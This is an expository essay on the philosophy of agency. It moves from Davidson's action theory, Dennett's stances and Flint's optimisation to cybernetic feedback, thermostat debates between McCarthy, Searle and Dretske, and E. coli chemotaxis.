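# What makes a system an agent rather than a mere physical process

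## The question and the three kinds of answer

An agent is a system whose behaviour is directed at goals. People are the standard example, and most writers on the subject would add at least some animals. But every agent is a physical thing, made of the same matter as rocks and rivers and subject to the same laws. What does calling it an agent add?

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, compare a sponge larva with a grain of sand in the sea. The larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable spot on a coral reef to anchor itself. The current tosses the grain of sand about, and the two might follow much the same path through the water. Chai and Railton still think they are fundamentally different, because the best explanation of the larva's movements, unlike the sand's, is that it uses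 input from outside and its own resources to accomplish something.

The laws of physics do not obviously distinguish agents from other physical processes. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, assumes that these laws are the same whether or not a volume of space contains a human, and asks what makes some volumes agents. He takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. His test for an entity is, roughly, that each part of it makes every other part more probable. Living organisms pass this test, but so do soap bubbles. He defines action and perception formally but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined.

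### Beliefs, desires and action

Philosophers have a standard account of action, which was developed to explain what people do. Its classic statement is a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argues that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind and believes that what he is doing is an action of that kind. The pro attitude is usually a desire, but it can also be a sense of duty or a passing whim. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason for the action, and claims that this reason both explains and causes the action.

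In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it. This desire and belief don't explain why he alerted the prowler, which he neither wanted nor foresaw. But alerting the prowler is still something he did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry explains, because on Davidson's view an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. The tumbling of a sand grain is not an action on this view, because it isn't intentional under any description.

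Davidson insists that the reason is a cause, since a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose a woman wants more exercise and believes that walking to work would provide it. This morning she walks to work, but only because her car has broken down. Her wish for exercise would justify the walk, but it has nothing to do with why she took it. A colleague who walks for the exercise does so because she wants it, and Davidson sees no better way to make sense of that "because" than as ordinary causation.

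According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, this causal theory is possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action. Davidson himself illustrated a persistent problem with it. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and intends to loosen his hold. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands let go. His state of mind has caused the movement he intended, but the movement happened to him and was not something he did. The belief and desire must therefore cause the movement in the right way, and philosophers have been trying to specify that way ever since.

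The sponge larva raises an earlier problem, which is whether it wants to be in the light and believes that the light is over there. Defenders of the causal theory usually take beliefs and desires to be representations, meaning internal states that stand for something, can be wrong about it, and guide behaviour because of what they stand for. It is far from clear that a larva has any. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires required language, which excludes every animal that cannot talk. Other philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, ascribe them to an animal whenever that best explains what it does, but this rule does not always give a clear answer. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has pointed out that an explanation by desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one by drives, and a drive need not represent anything.

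Artificial systems raise the same problem, since it is not obvious which of their internal states, if any, count as beliefs. A defender of the causal theory can reply that it was only ever an account of intentional agency, which is one central kind, and that there may be simpler kinds. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the larva is an agent.

### The wide sense in AI textbooks

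Computer scientists, by contrast, tend to start with a very broad definition. In the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment. Their examples include a person, a robot, a dog, a worm, a lamp, the wind and gravity. They call agents "purposive" if they prefer some states of the world to others and act to bring those states about, and they group the rest as "nature". They treat whether an agent is purposive as a modelling assumption, so a modeller may treat a dog as purposive for some applications but not for others. In the second edition, the chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* omits the wind and gravity from the list and adds a corporation. The third edition, published in 2023, keeps the division between purposive agents and nature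 in its section *Agents Situated in Environments*.

Another textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent almost as widely, as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts by which a system affects its surroundings. The phrase "can be viewed as" fits their warning, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, that the notion is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but Russell and Norvig don't think this would help anyone understand the calculator better.

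Philosophers also recognize this wide sense. Whenever one thing causes a change in another, we can say that the first acts on the second, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that agency is then virtually everywhere. The sand grain, for example, acts on the water it displaces. This usage is harmless, but it erases the contrast between the sand grain and the larva, so the philosophical dispute concerns the narrower sense, which involves goals.

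### Three stances

Much of that dispute uses vocabulary that the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett's example is the prediction that a branch will break off when the snows come.

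The design stance relies on a system's purpose and on the assumption that it will work as designed. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, illustrates this stance with a motel alarm clock. The traveller sets it and relies on it to wake him without thinking about the mechanism inside.

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system treats it as rational and ascribes beliefs and desires to it. Dennett's example is a chess-playing computer. Its opponent cannot hope to trace the electrical currents, and the program may be too complicated even for its designers to follow move by move. Instead, the opponent works out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine has about the position (and perhaps about the opponent's weakness for certain exchanges), and expects the machine to make it. This method can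 fail because the program has a flaw, because several moves are equally good, or because the opponent is a worse player than the machine and cannot find the best move. But Dennett thought that no other method was manageable against the best programs of his day.

All three stances can apply to the same object. A person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance toward the computer as its opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. Dennett calls the choice pragmatic. He considers the worry about whether the computer really has beliefs misplaced, because calling them "Intentional whatnots" instead would not change the predictions.

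### Three kinds of answer

Dennett's remark about the choice of stance suggests that the larva might count as an agent because it is useful to describe it as one. Saying "it is making for the light" lets us predict the larva better, or with less effort, than we otherwise could, while saying "it is making for the shore" does not help us predict the sand grain. Bennett points out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that an animal looks for food in many different ways, set off by many different sensory inputs. A purely physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that these episodes share and the rest of the animal's behaviour lacks, but a description by goals does. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats talk of agency as a form of compression, which researchers choose for its predictive power on a particular problem. His example is a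 slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist would describe a network of feedback loops, each correcting its distance from a set level, and would call that minimal agency. A developmental biologist would see plain goal-directed behaviour. A computer scientist would see an optimisation procedure without true agency, and a cognitive scientist would probably not call it an agent at all, since it has no memory system and no representation of a goal. Hallgren thinks none of them is simply wrong.

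Another kind of answer depends on where a system's purposes come from. Living things show what biologists call teleonomy, a goal-directed organisation that can be explained without a designer or a cause acting from the future. One source of teleonomy is natural selection. If sponge larvae swim toward light because ancestors that did so left more offspring, then the swimming is for something, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. Another possible source is self-maintenance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), on which even a bacterium is a minimal agent. It is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, and it regulates its exchanges with them in a way that keeps it in existence. Continuing to exist is then a goal of its own, and sets a norm by which its behaviour can go well or badly for it. The bacterium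 need not represent this goal, but it must have a metabolism, so Barandiaran and colleagues deny that existing artificial systems are agents even in this minimal sense. Dennett's paper also discusses selection. If we landed on a distant planet and had reason to think that its inhabitants had evolved, he argues, we could expect the intentional stance to work on them, because selection would have fitted their responses to their needs. For Dennett, then, selection is evidence that describing creatures by their goals will be useful, whereas on the teleonomic answer it is part of what gives them goals.

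Agency may instead depend on what happens inside the system. Two chess programs could always make the same moves even though one looks ahead, compares the positions it could reach and picks the best, while the other looks up each reply in an impossibly large table. The intentional stance would predict both equally well, but someone who locates agency in internal organisation may say that only the first pursues checkmate. The causal theory of action is a view of this kind, since it requires that a belief and a desire actually produce the behaviour. So is Chai and Railton's view, which treats "agency" as a process and an "agent" as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. Representation is among the capacities they look for. Some views of this kind require representations, while others require only the right pattern of cause and effect.

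### Instrumentalism and realism

These answers reflect a disagreement about what sort of fact agency is. Instrumentalism about agency is the view that "agent" is a useful way of describing a system and that there is no further fact about whether it is one. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, has a section headed "There's no observer-independent fact of the matter". Realism about agency is the view that being an agent is a feature the system has whether or not anyone describes it that way. For example, sponge larvae were swimming long before anyone existed to describe them. A realist who counts today's larvae as agents will say that those early larvae were agents in the same way. An instrumentalist can agree that "agent" would have been a good description of them, had anyone been there to use it, but will deny that there is any further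 fact about whether they were agents.

Instrumentalism pairs only loosely with the appeal to useful descriptions, and realism only loosely with the appeals to purposes and to internal causes. How well a description predicts a system depends on the system as well as on the person describing it, so someone could hold that agency can be detected only through the intentional stance and that the stance picks out a real pattern. Dennett came to hold a similar view about belief.

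### What agency is not

Three related ideas are easy to mistake for agency. One is consciousness, which means having experiences. Dennett says we treat the chess computer as having goals whether or not we think it is conscious, and we can ask whether a sponge larva's swimming has a goal without first settling whether the larva has experiences.

Moral responsibility is another question. Nobody blames the larva for settling on the wrong part of the reef. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their own desires move them. This capacity seems much more relevant to praise and blame than merely pursuing a goal.

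Companies use the label "AI agent" for software that carries out tasks for a user. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and the polling company Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI said they were exploring or building agents. Rickard, in *Norvig's Agent Definition*, complained in 2023 that people were using the term for everything from chatbots to "for loops", the programming instruction that repeats a step a set number of times. A product with that label might be an agent on all three kinds of answer or on none, and one would have to examine the system to tell.

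## A falling stone and a thermostat

A stone thrown off a cliff always ends up at the bottom. Aristotle thought heavy things fall because they are moving toward their natural place, and we can still easily say that the stone "wants" to reach the ground. Hardly anyone thinks the stone is an agent, but explaining why it isn't takes some work.

### Everything maximises something

We can't distinguish agents from stones just by saying that agents maximise something. Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent's goals by a utility function, which gives each outcome or history a number for how desirable it is. A history is the full record of what a system has taken in and done. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) lets utility depend on the whole history so far, which is reasonable because people care about how things came about as well as how they turned out. But with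 that freedom, whatever a stone does also maximises some utility function.

To see why, let h* be the history that actually occurs, and define a utility function u as follows:

u(h*) = 1, and u(h) = 0 for every other history h.

The function u assigns 1 to the stone's actual fall and 0 to anything else it could have done, so the stone maximises u. If the stone had hovered in mid-air, it would have maximised a different function, one that assigns 1 to hovering.

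Asking what the system would have done in other circumstances doesn't help. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations, and every policy maximises some function that assigns numbers to histories. If the policy involves no randomness, the function can give 1 to each history in which every action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to the rest. A system that follows the policy is then certain to score 1, whatever its surroundings do. If the policy involves randomness, the function can give every history the same number, since every policy maximises that.

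Every system maximises some utility function, so doing so cannot distinguish agents from other systems. These functions are also useless for prediction, because nobody can write them down without already knowing what the system does. Orseau and colleagues face a related problem in their method, which compares describing a system as an agent with describing it as a device, that is, directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. They note that if every device also has an agent description, the method may classify everything as an agent, and they suggest penalising complicated utility functions more heavily to compensate.

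Even if we allow only simple utility functions that someone could state in advance, the stone still qualifies, because "the lower the better" is very simple. Dennett answers that attributing goals to something has to improve our predictions. In his essay *True Believers* (1981), he imagines someone claiming that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. But we already knew it would, so the claim doesn't improve our predictions.

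The stone is another of Dennett's examples. Orseau and colleagues point out that a desire to reach the ground explains its fall less well than physics does. Anyone who appeals to the desire must also explain why the stone follows a parabola and not some other path, whereas Newtonian physics gives the path directly. For example, a stone thrown sideways at 10 metres per second from a height of 20 metres lands about two seconds later and 20 metres away, and neither number follows from the desire alone.

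One description of the stone as minimising something does yield the parabola, however. Physicists assign to each possible path a quantity called the action, which is the stone's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight. Of all the paths from one given point to another in a given time, the stone takes the one with the least action. Although we could say that the stone is trying to keep its action low, this doesn't help us work out where the stone will end up, as a goal should, because the principle takes the end point and the time of arrival as inputs. The principle is also mathematically equivalent to Newton's law of motion, so using it is still taking the physical stance, and it predicts nothing that Newton's law does not.

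An obstacle will also stop the stone for good. If it lands on a ledge halfway down the cliff, it may lie there for centuries, a few centimetres from the edge. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. The filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet, but a card in between stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way over the wall. Perhaps, then, an agent is distinguished by reaching the same end despite disturbances.

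### A ball in a bowl

A ball in a smooth bowl behaves somewhat like this. It rolls to the bottom from wherever we release it, and if we knock it partway up the side, it rolls back.

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint built a definition on this feature in his essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020). He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a computer that calculates the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess partway through, the next steps correct it and the computer still arrives at the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Another example is a group of people building a house. If someone takes down a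 few walls overnight, the builders put them up again. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

This definition is clearly better than the one based on maximising because it depends on what would happen under conditions that have not occurred. A system can therefore fail to meet it, as the billiard balls do.

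Flint's definition does include the ball in the bowl, however, and he accepts this. He says the ball shows a weak degree of optimisation because it withstands only a few kinds of disturbance. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, we can put a barrier in the ball's way and expect the robot to lift the ball over it. The ball and robot together withstand many more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, and Flint sees a continuous gradient between the two cases. He also treats goal-directed agents as only some of the optimising systems. He counts a growing tree as an optimising system, since it will keep growing if we cut off a branch, but not as a goal-directed agent. Including the ball is therefore not a mistake, but it means we cannot use his definition alone to determine what makes something an agent.

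A metal bar is a harder case. If we heat one end and then leave the bar alone, the temperature evens out along its length. The same happens from almost any starting pattern that doesn't melt the bar, and if we warm a spot in the middle, the bar evens out again. Is the bar optimising for an even temperature? Flint considers a similar question about the whole universe, which drifts toward disorder, and answers that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already disordered, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. The same answer works for the bar if we count the arrangements of its atoms, because the overwhelming majority of them correspond to an even temperature. But if we count patterns of temperature, the even ones are a tiny minority, and the bar counts as optimising. We could even add variables that always reset to zero, which would make the basin as large as we liked while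 the target stayed the same size. Whether a system meets Flint's definition therefore depends on which variables we choose to describe it, even though the definition looks purely physical.

The definition also leaves out some things that look like agents. Someone who only wants to keep a chess position undisturbed is not moving from a large set of configurations to a smaller one. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no fixed target, since she would always prefer to go faster.

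Flint draws another distinction, which he calls retargetability, that seems more promising. A very small change to the robot's memory could give it the goal of putting the ball on the rim, and the whole system would then tend toward that state instead. Without the robot, we could only change where the ball ends up by reshaping the bowl. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimisation and agents, distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to make the relevant changes. This is surely right, but it leaves "trying" unexplained. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* still lists a definition of optimisation among the group's core research problems.

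### How negative feedback works

A thermostat is easy to retarget because it has a dial. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the setting. If the reading is more than a degree below the setting, the thermostat switches the furnace on. The furnace warms the room until the reading is more than a degree above the setting, and then the thermostat switches the furnace off. The room cools and the cycle begins again.

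Engineers call this feedback because the heat the system puts out affects the temperature reading it takes in. The feedback is negative because it counteracts the error. When a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker, the feedback is positive because each round adds to the sound, producing a howl.

A timer that runs a heater for twenty minutes in every hour may keep a room at 20 degrees on an ordinary winter's day. But if someone opens a window, the heater will still run for only twenty minutes, and the room will get cold. The thermostat would run the furnace for longer, because what it does depends on how far the room's temperature is from the setting.

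The arithmetic is simple for a regulator that corrects in proportion to the error. Let e be the gap between the setting and the actual temperature, and suppose that every minute the regulator changes the temperature by k times the gap. Then

e (next minute) = (1 − k) × e (now).

If k is 0.5, a gap of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. If k is 2.5, the regulator overcorrects, and the gap goes from 4 to −6, then 9, then −13.5. So a correction in the right direction can still drive a system away from its target if it is too strong.

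The thermostat has one part that measures the temperature and another that holds the setting, and the difference between them controls a furnace with its own energy supply. The ball in the bowl has no such parts, and nothing compares its position with anything. One might still say that the ball has negative feedback, since gravity pulls it back more strongly the further it is up the side, and an equation for the ball could look much like the one for the regulator. But a 1951 definition by the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, cited by the historian Otto Mayr, requires a feedback control system to compare variables and use the difference as a means of control.

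### Purpose as feedback

The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that feedback of this kind makes behaviour purposeful. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

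Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately leave out how the object works. They first separate active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, in which it does not. A thrown object behaves passively, so this first step excludes the stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

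Something can be useful for a purpose without being purposeful in this sense. A clock is designed to tell the time, but its hands don't move toward any final condition. People use guns to hit targets, but a gun works just as well when fired at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo that steers toward its target intrinsically purposeful, because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

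Unlike the gun, the torpedo uses negative feedback, meaning that signals from the target change its course while it is moving. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way, and they say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require such feedback. This is hard to reconcile with their own classification, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they use "feedback" in two ways, both for any signal from the goal, such as the one from the frog that sets off the strike, and for continuous correction, which alone makes behaviour teleological.

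Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that a machine that overcorrects, like the regulator with k at 2.5, behaves much like a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. They therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

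They also had an answer to an old worry about purpose. Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, as if this evening's warm room switched on the furnace this afternoon. With feedback, the present gap between the thermostat's reading and its setting switches on the furnace, and the whole process can be as deterministic as the fall of a stone.

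It is hard to tell whether Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were realists or instrumentalists about purpose. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", they define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admit that this is vague. But they also say that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They argue that a person who decides to drink chooses only the goal, and the muscles follow without being told how far to contract. This is plausible for people, but it doesn't carry over easily to a target-seeking torpedo, which they have agreed to judge only from the outside.

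### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that Rosenblueth and colleagues' definitions were far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observes that on their definition of behaviour, a still object is "behaving" whenever the things around it move. This is true but is not a serious problem, since Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the definition is too broad to be useful and rely on later divisions to narrow it.

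Taylor's complaint about "correlation" is more serious, because the definition of a goal depends on that word. He notes that they never explain it, and that in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, almost anything that comes to rest has reached a correlation with something. A torpedo that misses, runs out of fuel and sinks has reached a definite correlation with the sea floor. The natural reason to call the ship its goal, rather than the sea floor, is that the navy built it to hit ships, and Taylor thought it difficult to identify an inanimate object's goal without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

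Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked the reader to imagine a car that follows a man along a road, plainly in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of mechanical sensors and controls is driving it. The example suggests that we can recognise pursuit without knowing what is controlling the car. If the man dodges left, the car turns left. The torpedo turns toward the ship in the same way and does nothing similar for the sea floor, so its behaviour gives us some reason, apart from the navy's plans, to call the ship its goal.

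But Nahas reports that the reply also widened their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass or a weighted roulette wheel. A compass needle swings back to north when we push it, much as the ball rolls back to the bottom of the bowl. If the needle's movement is purposeful, the ball's seems to be purposeful too.

Taylor's own view, given in a rejoinder, was that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. He used "desire" and "belief" broadly. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor's view is close to the account of action that Davidson later made famous, and it excludes the torpedo and the compass unless they too have beliefs and desires.

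Another problem with appealing to signals from the goal is that the goal may not exist. A cat will wait for a mouse at an empty mousehole, though no mouse is sending it signals. A defender of feedback can reply that a feedback system controls its own input rather than the outside object. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. A thermostat also controls its input. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat will keep the furnace off while the rest of the room gets cold, because the reading is not too low. On this account, the cat is trying to bring about a certain perception, and it can try whether or not there is a mouse.

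The reply seems to work, but it locates the goal in a setting inside the system, whereas the aim of the 1943 paper was to identify purpose from the outside.

### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Taylor held that purpose requires beliefs and desires, which raises the question of whether a thermostat could have any. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that it could. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he gives a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no other opinions, not even about whether the heat is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

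McCarthy didn't think that anyone needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat. He called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us to predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, and he discussed the case because its simplicity makes it easy to see what the ascription involves. Such ascriptions become a little more useful when there are several thermostats. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

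In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle rejects as absurd McCarthy's view that a "hunk of metal" on the wall has beliefs in the same sense that our spouses and children do. Searle says the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this must be false. He asks what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He adds that if thermostats have minds, then minds are everywhere, and we lose the distinction that a theory of the mind was supposed to explain.

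The last point is strong, and it resembles the trouble with utility functions. But McCarthy's ascription is not quite as empty as the utility function that gives 1 to whatever happens. We can use it to predict that the thermostat will respond to a cold draught and that a lamp near the sensor will mislead it. The appeal to what everyone knows is weaker, because McCarthy can agree that a thermostat's belief is nothing like a person's faith or anxiety and still maintain that the two have something in common. Searle has shown that they have very little in common.

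Dennett's position lies between them. Orseau and colleagues report that he describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They explain that the mechanical description, "if it is colder than the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the temperature close to the setting". For the stone, the mechanical description is much simpler. Orseau and colleagues go on to turn this comparison into a measurement.

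### The enlarged thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett also asks what would have to change for the thermostat to have beliefs about heat in particular. He first concedes that McCarthy attributed too much to the thermostat, which has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it "believes" that something is too F or too G, and that doing K will help. Nothing inside the mechanism makes its states about temperature, since the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to a float and a valve, and could regulate the speed of a train with other connections.

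Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out people who are huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also now chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job. A mechanism that responds to shivering people, winter in Canada and the price of fuel would make no sense as the controller of a water tank. Fewer and fewer interpretations fit its internal states, until in practice only one is left, although Dennett insists that there is never only one in principle. At that point, he says, we credit the device with beliefs about heat and about this very room. He sees no single moment in this process at which real representation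 begins.

The extra eyes and ears change the thermostat physically, but it is a further question whether that change bears on agency. When the lamp warms its sensor, the simple thermostat lets the room freeze because it has no other information. The enlarged one could detect that the people in the room are shivering, conclude that the sensor is wrong and turn on the heat. Redescribing the simple thermostat can't give it this ability. The enlarged thermostat would also fail in most other jobs, which is a fact about the device rather than about us. These differences count against the view that agency is nothing but a convenient way of talking. But an instrumentalist could accept all of this and reply that the added complexity makes talk of beliefs more useful, and that there is still no further fact about whether the device really has them.

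Searle would deny that the device is even getting closer to having beliefs. In the same 1980 paper, he considers a computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, and argues that these add no understanding because the computer only receives more symbols to process. He and Dennett could agree on everything the enlarged thermostat would do. They disagree about whether a rich enough set of connections between inner states and the world makes those states beliefs, or whether belief needs something that no number of connections can supply. The example doesn't settle this, but it does show that the connections come in degrees, so anyone who identifies agency with them should expect agency to come in degrees too.

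### Whose purpose?

The simple thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees because its owner likes it that way, and the enlarged one buys fuel and checks the weather stripping for the same reason.

The philosopher Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) discusses a thermostat with a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. When the room gets cold enough, the strip closes a circuit that turns on the furnace. The strip controls a furnace, rather than a doorbell or nothing at all, because its shape indicates the temperature and a designer who knew this wired it to the furnace. What the strip indicates helps explain what the thermostat does, but only through the designer's knowledge and wishes, so the thermostat's purpose comes from the designer.

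A thermostat that holds the room at 30 degrees when the dial is set to 20 is faulty, but nothing has gone badly for the thermostat. It fails to meet a standard that we set. If the owner decided to grow orchids and was happy with 30 degrees, the same behaviour would no longer be a fault for any practical purpose.

Nahas makes a similar objection to the whole cybernetic approach. A long tradition including Aristotle and Kant distinguishes extrinsic purpose, which a maker or user gives to a thing, from intrinsic purpose, which organisms have through their own growth, survival and reproduction. When Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", they meant that it seeks a target while it is running, which a gun does not do, and not that the target matters to it. Nahas argues that the feedback account cannot make sense of the traditional distinction, because a goal must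 originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. On his view, we can explain the purposes of machines by appeal to organisms, but not the reverse.

One can accept Dretske's point about origins without agreeing that it disqualifies the thermostat. A soldier who takes all his orders from someone else is still an agent when he carries them out, though he also has goals of his own, such as staying alive, and the thermostat has none. Dennett goes further in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), arguing that our purposes also come from outside us, because natural selection shaped us much as engineers shape machines. If a purpose that comes from elsewhere is not real, then nobody has real purposes. Dretske's side needs to explain why it matters whether a purpose comes from a designer or from natural selection, which involves no designer.

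## A bacterium swimming toward food: purpose in living things

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, reliably finds its way to food, and biologists know most of the steps by which it does so. If this behaviour has a purpose, that purpose didn't come from an engineer or an owner, as a thermostat's does. We can therefore ask whether the purpose is anything more than the mechanism, and if so, where it comes from.

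### How E. coli climbs a gradient

E. coli swims with its flagella, long filaments that motors turn like propellers. The University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* describes two kinds of movement. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle behind the cell and push it forward in a "run". When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" until it sets off in a new direction. A cell this small has so little momentum that the water would halt it within a ten-millionth of a millimetre if its motors stopped. Unlike a thrown stone, it has to keep supplying the energy for its movement.

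On average, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis*. The figures vary somewhat between experiments. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, which covers 2,551 cells, gives averages of 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 seconds for tumbles, with an average turn of 57 degrees per tumble.

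The cell cannot steer toward food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so its runs toward higher concentrations last longer. Earlier studies cited in *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* found that runs up the gradient were about 1.5 times as long as runs down it, although some of the 23 cells in that paper's own experiment showed no difference. Even a modest bias can move the cell toward food. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds straight up the gradient and 0.8 seconds straight down. Each pair of runs takes it 24 micrometres up and 16 down, for a net gain of 8 micrometres, or roughly four times its length.

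To do this, the cell must detect that the concentration is rising. Comparing its front with its back wouldn't work, because a moving cell meets more molecules at the front whichever way it swims. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that the cell compares concentrations over time. They took *Salmonella*, which swims in much the same way, and suddenly changed the concentration of an attractant from one uniform level to another. Although there was then no gradient in the liquid, the bacteria tumbled after a drop and swam more smoothly than usual after a rise.

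Segall, Block and Berg later measured how far back the comparison reaches in E. coli. They report in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) that the cell gives the past second a positive weight and the previous three seconds a negative weight, and responds to the difference. If we simplify the weights to plain averages, then

response = (average concentration over the past second) − (average over the three seconds before that).

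Suppose the concentration starts at 100 units and rises by 2 units every second as the cell swims. After four seconds the two averages are 107 and 103, so the difference is +4 and the cell tumbles less. If the concentration falls at the same rate, the averages are 93 and 97, and the difference is −4. In uniform surroundings the difference is zero, whether the concentration is 100 or 10,000.

The comparison depends on a short chain of chemical reactions. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractant molecules outside the cell and control an enzyme, CheA, inside it. CheA passes phosphate groups to a protein, CheY, which makes the motors turn clockwise when it carries a phosphate. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA shuts down, CheY quickly loses its phosphate, and the cell keeps running.

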